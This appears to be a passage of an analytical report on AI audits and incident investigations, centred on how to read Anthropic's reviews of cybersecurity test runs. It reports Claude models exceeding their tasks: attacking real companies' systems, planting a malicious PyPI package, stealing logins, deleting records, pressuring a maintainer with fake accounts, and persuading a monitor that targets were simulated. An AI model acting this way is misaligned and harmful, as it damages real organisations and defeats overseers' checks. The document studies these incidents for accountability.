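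The first task is close to New York City's audit, where an outsider with enough results hardly needs to see inside the tool. The second resembles an audit of a company that might cheat, where the auditor needed access. Letting outsiders ask unlimited questions without seeing inside the model may therefore be enough for the first task but nearly useless for the second. When the auditors faced kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, more access sometimes failed to help, but using a larger auditor still did.

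These are simulations, and two of the three used tiny models of made-up data, so the results don't show how many questions an auditor of a frontier model needs. Goyal and colleagues also varied only three resources, leaving out the documents, logs and interviews that provided most of the evidence in METR's study of Anthropic. Their method gives a minimum for what an auditor can achieve, since a cleverer one might do better with the same resources. Their broader point holds up well: a law that promises auditors "access" without tying it to the question may give them the wrong kind.

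The problem of secrecy may be easier to solve than it looks. In August 2026 AVERI and Google tested one of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in an encrypted computing environment. Google couldn't see AVERI's test questions, and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights. According to MINT Research, some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, and Google's own services helped to verify the set-up. AVERI and Google published the method but no safety score, and AVERI reported its results to Google confidentially. So the technique can protect both sides' secrets while the public still doesn't know whether the model is safe.

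### Cost, standards and false comfort

Cost is the weakest objection to audits of the largest developers. For a developer at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would take 0.2% of a year's revenue. But the estimates are loose, and they may understate the burden on the engineers who must answer the auditor's questions. Skilled auditors may also be harder to find than the money to hire them, as the shortage of groups able to examine frontier models suggests. In Illinois the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, so a company that cared only about money might find a violation no more expensive than a thorough audit. The federal bill would allow penalties of $1 million for each day.

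The lack of agreed standards is a more serious problem. According to Xinhua, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two auditing laws because national and international standards were still developing and the state would add its own. OpenAI supported both laws. The association has an interest in fewer rules, but it is right that the standards are unfinished. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and hardly any exist for frontier AI. Two careful auditors could therefore disagree about whether a developer that skipped a test had "substantially complied". But delaying audits until standards are ready could slow the development of those standards, since accountants developed many of theirs by doing audits and arguing about the failures.

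The hardest objection to answer is that a pass can make people less careful. Facebook's assessments gave regulators reason to believe that somebody was monitoring the company. A customer who reads that an AI developer passed its audit probably won't check whether the auditor examined the model they use, or for how long. Publishing the audit's scope and level of assurance beside the verdict would help the few readers who check. The others would be safer if laws stopped companies from advertising an audit of their own framework as proof that their products are safe. The Illinois rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk might forbid some of this advertising, but nobody can test that in court until the law takes effect in 2027.

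### OpenAI's agreement with California

A company can also meet a requirement that is too weak for its purpose. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general so that he wouldn't object to its restructuring. The memorandum left the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business and gave the Foundation a year to appoint one more director who didn't sit on the business's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

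In *OpenAI Report Card*, campaigners judged that in its first year under the agreement the company had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, "but not the intent". Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Christiano and Zico Kolter, serve only on its board. The other nine also sit on the board of the business, where investors expect a return, and could outvote the two whenever the mission and profits conflicted.

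The arithmetic is right and gives good reason to doubt that the Foundation can act independently. The campaigners' claim about intent is more open to argument, since the attorney general negotiated the number and could have asked for a majority, though he may have wanted one and settled for less. Their complaint that the appointment came late and looked like public relations is weak, because OpenAI met the deadline weeks early.

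The campaigners say the agreement also requires the Foundation to staff and resource its Safety and Security Committee properly. Their only evidence on this point was other critics' doubts and OpenAI's record, including the Hugging Face attack. Anyone can count directors on a website, but judging the committee would require access to its budget, staff list and minutes, and an agreed definition of "properly".

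## How should a reader take a published finding apart?

A reader can usually work out how much a verdict means from the documents published with it, by taking these steps in order:

1. Find the exact question, which is often narrower than the headline.
2. Find who set the question and who chose the investigator.
3. Find the standard, meaning both the rule and how sure the investigators had to be.
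4. List the evidence they saw and the evidence they didn't see.
5. Separate what the investigators found from what the commissioning party announced.
6. Rewrite the verdict as one full sentence with all its limits.
7. Ask which verdicts were possible at all.
8. Decide how far to change your mind.

Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026 is a good case to practise on because the company rechecked it within weeks and changed its verdict.

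### What Anthropic reported

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests for anything similar. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

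All six were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online, and attacked that instead. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
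- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public library of software for the programming language Python. Fifteen real systems ran the package. Mythos 5 collected login details from one of them and used these to get further into a security company's systems.
- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

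### From the question to the full sentence

Anthropic's *question* was whether Claude had got online from test environments that should have been sealed off. That question excluded training, and tests in which someone had deliberately turned the internet on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was running such tests on Mythos 5 that same month. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's July count does not include this incident.

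Anthropic set the question and chose its own staff as investigators. They worked with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments had the open connection. Both companies had a reason to prefer an explanation that made the incidents look like a technical slip.

The *standard* for an incident was unauthorised access to an organisation's live systems. Fifteen systems ran the code that Mythos 5 had planted, but only the security company it then broke into counts towards the three incidents. Anthropic also judged that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that surrounds a model in a test. Anthropic gave no rule for telling the two kinds of failure apart, and relied mostly on the models' written reasoning, which generally described their targets as part of a simulation.

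The *evidence* was 141,006 transcripts of the runs. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the day after it began its review, so its staff can't have read every transcript. It later explained that AI agents had searched them. Anthropic had not yet rerun the models to see whether they would do the same again, and no outsider had seen the transcripts.

Because Anthropic both commissioned and conducted the investigation, a reader has to separate its findings from its presentation of them. What the models did is a finding, while the "cautious optimism" Anthropic drew from it is the company's own view. So is its comparison with OpenAI, whose models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw while Claude used access that was already open. The comparison is accurate, but it has no bearing on how Claude behaved once it was online. News coverage simplified the result further. Axios' *Anthropic's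 models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) described a review of "more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs" but left out the important condition that Claude could have obtained internet access in those runs.

The July verdict can be written as one full sentence: Anthropic's own staff, working with the firm that had built the faulty tests, used AI agents to search 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which the staff believed Claude could have got online, found six in which it broke into the live systems of three organisations, and judged, mainly from what the models had written about their beliefs, that the test set-up was more to blame than the models.

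As for *which verdicts were possible*, the search could prove that break-ins had happened but not that there were no others, since it covered only one class of run and the agents could miss things. A verdict against the models was possible but unlikely, because researchers would need experiments to show that a model had ignored evidence in front of it, and Anthropic published within a week. Even so, its report contained some evidence for that verdict. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and carried on.

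### Six runs out of how many?

Six out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate depends on which runs are counted in the denominator, and which runs to count depends on the question being asked.

| Runs counted | Harmful runs | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the transcripts Anthropic searched by September, including training | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million | How often Claude broke into real systems across all this work |
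| Cybersecurity tests that Anthropic thought could reach the internet | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 | How often such a test ended in a break-in |
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 with the internet on | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 | How often this model overstepped its task when online |
| Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident | Roughly 80% | 4 in 5 | How often this model would do severe harm in much the same situation |

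The AISI figure comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It counts any unsanctioned action that affected real people or organisations, not only break-ins, so the rows don't all measure the same event. The last two rows also cover only the model that behaved worst. But the gap between one in 23,500 and one in five is far too large for those differences alone to explain. Most of the 141,006 runs probably gave the model no occasion to break in, because it could reach its intended target or never detected the connection.

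The most useful denominator for judging the models would be the number of runs in which the connection really was open and the model came across it. Anthropic has not published that number. If it were 1,000, an invented figure, the July rate would be 0.6%, about 140 times the rate the published numbers imply. A company might reasonably use the larger denominator to decide how urgently to fix its test environments, but anyone deciding whether to give Claude an internet connection and a difficult hacking task needs the smaller one.

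### How far to change your mind

A reader can work out the effect of a clean result with invented numbers. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has a serious problem, and that the problem is equally likely to be in any of the places where it could be. An inquiry that looks in the right place will detect it 80% of the time, and it never raises a false alarm.

If 300 of 1,000 such companies have the problem and each inquiry covers a fifth of the places, the inquiries cover the right place at 60 of the 300 and detect the problem at 48. The other 252 companies with the problem get a clean result, as do the 700 without it. A company with a clean result therefore has a 252 in 952 chance of having the problem, or about 26%.

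| Share of places covered | Companies with the problem that get a clean result | All clean results | Belief after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| A fifth | 252 | 952 | 26% |
| Half | 180 | 880 | 20% |
| All | 60 | 760 | 8% |

If *p* is the belief beforehand, *d* the chance of detection and *c* the share covered, the belief after a clean result is *p*(1 − *dc*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *dc*) + (1 − *p*)]. For a full inquiry, this gives 0.3 × 0.2 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.06 ÷ 0.76, or about 8%.

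Coverage and detection appear in the formula only as a product, so a full search that detects the problem 40% of the time counts the same as a search of half the ground that detects it 80% of the time. In tests of AI models, detection may be the weaker of the two. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks.

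The assumption that the problem is equally likely to be anywhere also matters. If the commissioning party has a rough idea where the problem is and draws the boundary to avoid it, the searched fifth might have only a 5% chance of containing any problem that exists. A clean result would then lower the reader's belief that there is a problem only from 30% to 29%. Good investigators search the most likely places first. The July review covered about 0.03% as many transcripts as Anthropic searched later, yet found three of the four incidents now known.

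In July, a reader had good reason to believe that the six break-ins happened, because Anthropic had little motive to invent them and had reported them to the companies it could reach. The report gave much less reason to believe that there were no others, or that the models were not at fault.

### What changed in September

Both doubts were justified. In September Anthropic reported that its agents had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Its staff found them in August while putting together records for METR's upcoming investigation. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs.

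Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and more often if its designers had tuned it on the known cases. Using Claude to review Claude's behavior is also risky. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated, and so missed the Mythos 5 incident.

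The company also withdrew its July verdict on the models. It now attributed their conduct to two forms of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, which meant reading evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and *recklessness*, which meant pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. It conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

Several experiments on Mythos 5 led to this change. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result the original had received during the attack, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, though the original had clearly said so about only 1%. In another test, researchers returned to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replies mentioning that it might be real rose from about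 11% to 88%, but the model still went outside its test environment about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time. It dropped its original route to the upload only when a message stated outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the upload in 22% of attempts.

One of the July report's more hopeful points also weakened. Anthropic had noted that its newest model stopped when it realised its target was real, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking, so the original stop may have been luck. The September report also mentions that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, a fact missing from the July report.

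AISI reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5 from its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI had a reason to blame the model, since AISI itself had left internet access on, while Anthropic had a reason to blame the test. Both found fault with the model, which is good evidence against it.

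### METR's inquiry

Anthropic announced in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and be able to run the models involved. By September they had signed an agreement for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides can extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

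Neither company has published a list of agreed questions like the seven in the OpenAI inquiry, so METR's general proposals of July are the best guide. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to establish what "motives" drove an AI system's misbehaviour and how training and deployment gave rise to them. OpenAI's mandate had left out training. Anthropic looked for a cause in its own training and found no single one, so an outsider could add most by examining training.

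On paper, the terms are much better than those of the OpenAI inquiry, which had six days on site and a closed period of 18 days. The right to publish is less clear. Anthropic's October arrangement with METR covers reports on incidents and gives Anthropic no veto. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. But in the reviews it published in November, METR described a broader right to redact any non-public information. It isn't clear which version applies to the incident inquiry, which Anthropic and METR had agreed on before either version.

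No results were public by early December 2026. Eight weeks from the September announcement would have ended in early November, but METR's list of publications on 23 November included no report on these incidents. The most likely explanation is an extension, and the delay is not evidence for or against Anthropic. Preparing for the inquiry has already led Anthropic to discover the fourth incident.

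### The opposite mistake

A narrow or paid inquiry can still be right. Anthropic investigated itself in July, hurriedly and with a narrow question, and its account of the six break-ins has held up except for its omissions. A reader who dismissed the whole report as public relations would have been further from the truth than one who believed all of it.

An investigator's bias can make some findings more convincing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a neutral investigator reports 80% of real problems and raises a false alarm at 10% of sound companies. An investigator who leans towards the client reports only 40% of real problems, but raises a false alarm at 2% of sound companies, because only strong evidence overcomes her reluctance. The reader again starts by putting the chance of a real problem at 30%.

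| Investigator | Belief after an adverse finding | Belief after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 77% | 9% |
| Leans towards the client | 90% | 21% |

The lenient investigator's clean result is much weaker evidence than the neutral investigator's. Her criticism is stronger evidence, but only if leniency suppresses weak accusations more than strong ones. If leniency halved both rates, to 40% and 5%, her adverse finding would leave the reader at 77%, the same as the neutral investigator's.

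If Gyges is right that METR is too close to Anthropic, a reader has reason to give METR's reassurances less weight and its November finding about the warning threshold more. Citing those ties as a reason to ignore both would be inconsistent.

A reader also has to check whether the finding went against the commissioning party's interest. Anthropic's September reassessment mostly did, since it blamed the company's models, where the July verdict had blamed a faulty test. But Anthropic knew that METR would soon read the same transcripts, and it cited the incidents in support of slowing AI development across the industry, a policy it already favoured. The reassessment still deserves more weight than the July verdict, partly because Anthropic published the experiments behind it and a full transcript for others to examine.

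Comparisons between companies can also mislead, because a developer that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that has never searched. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other developers, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5.
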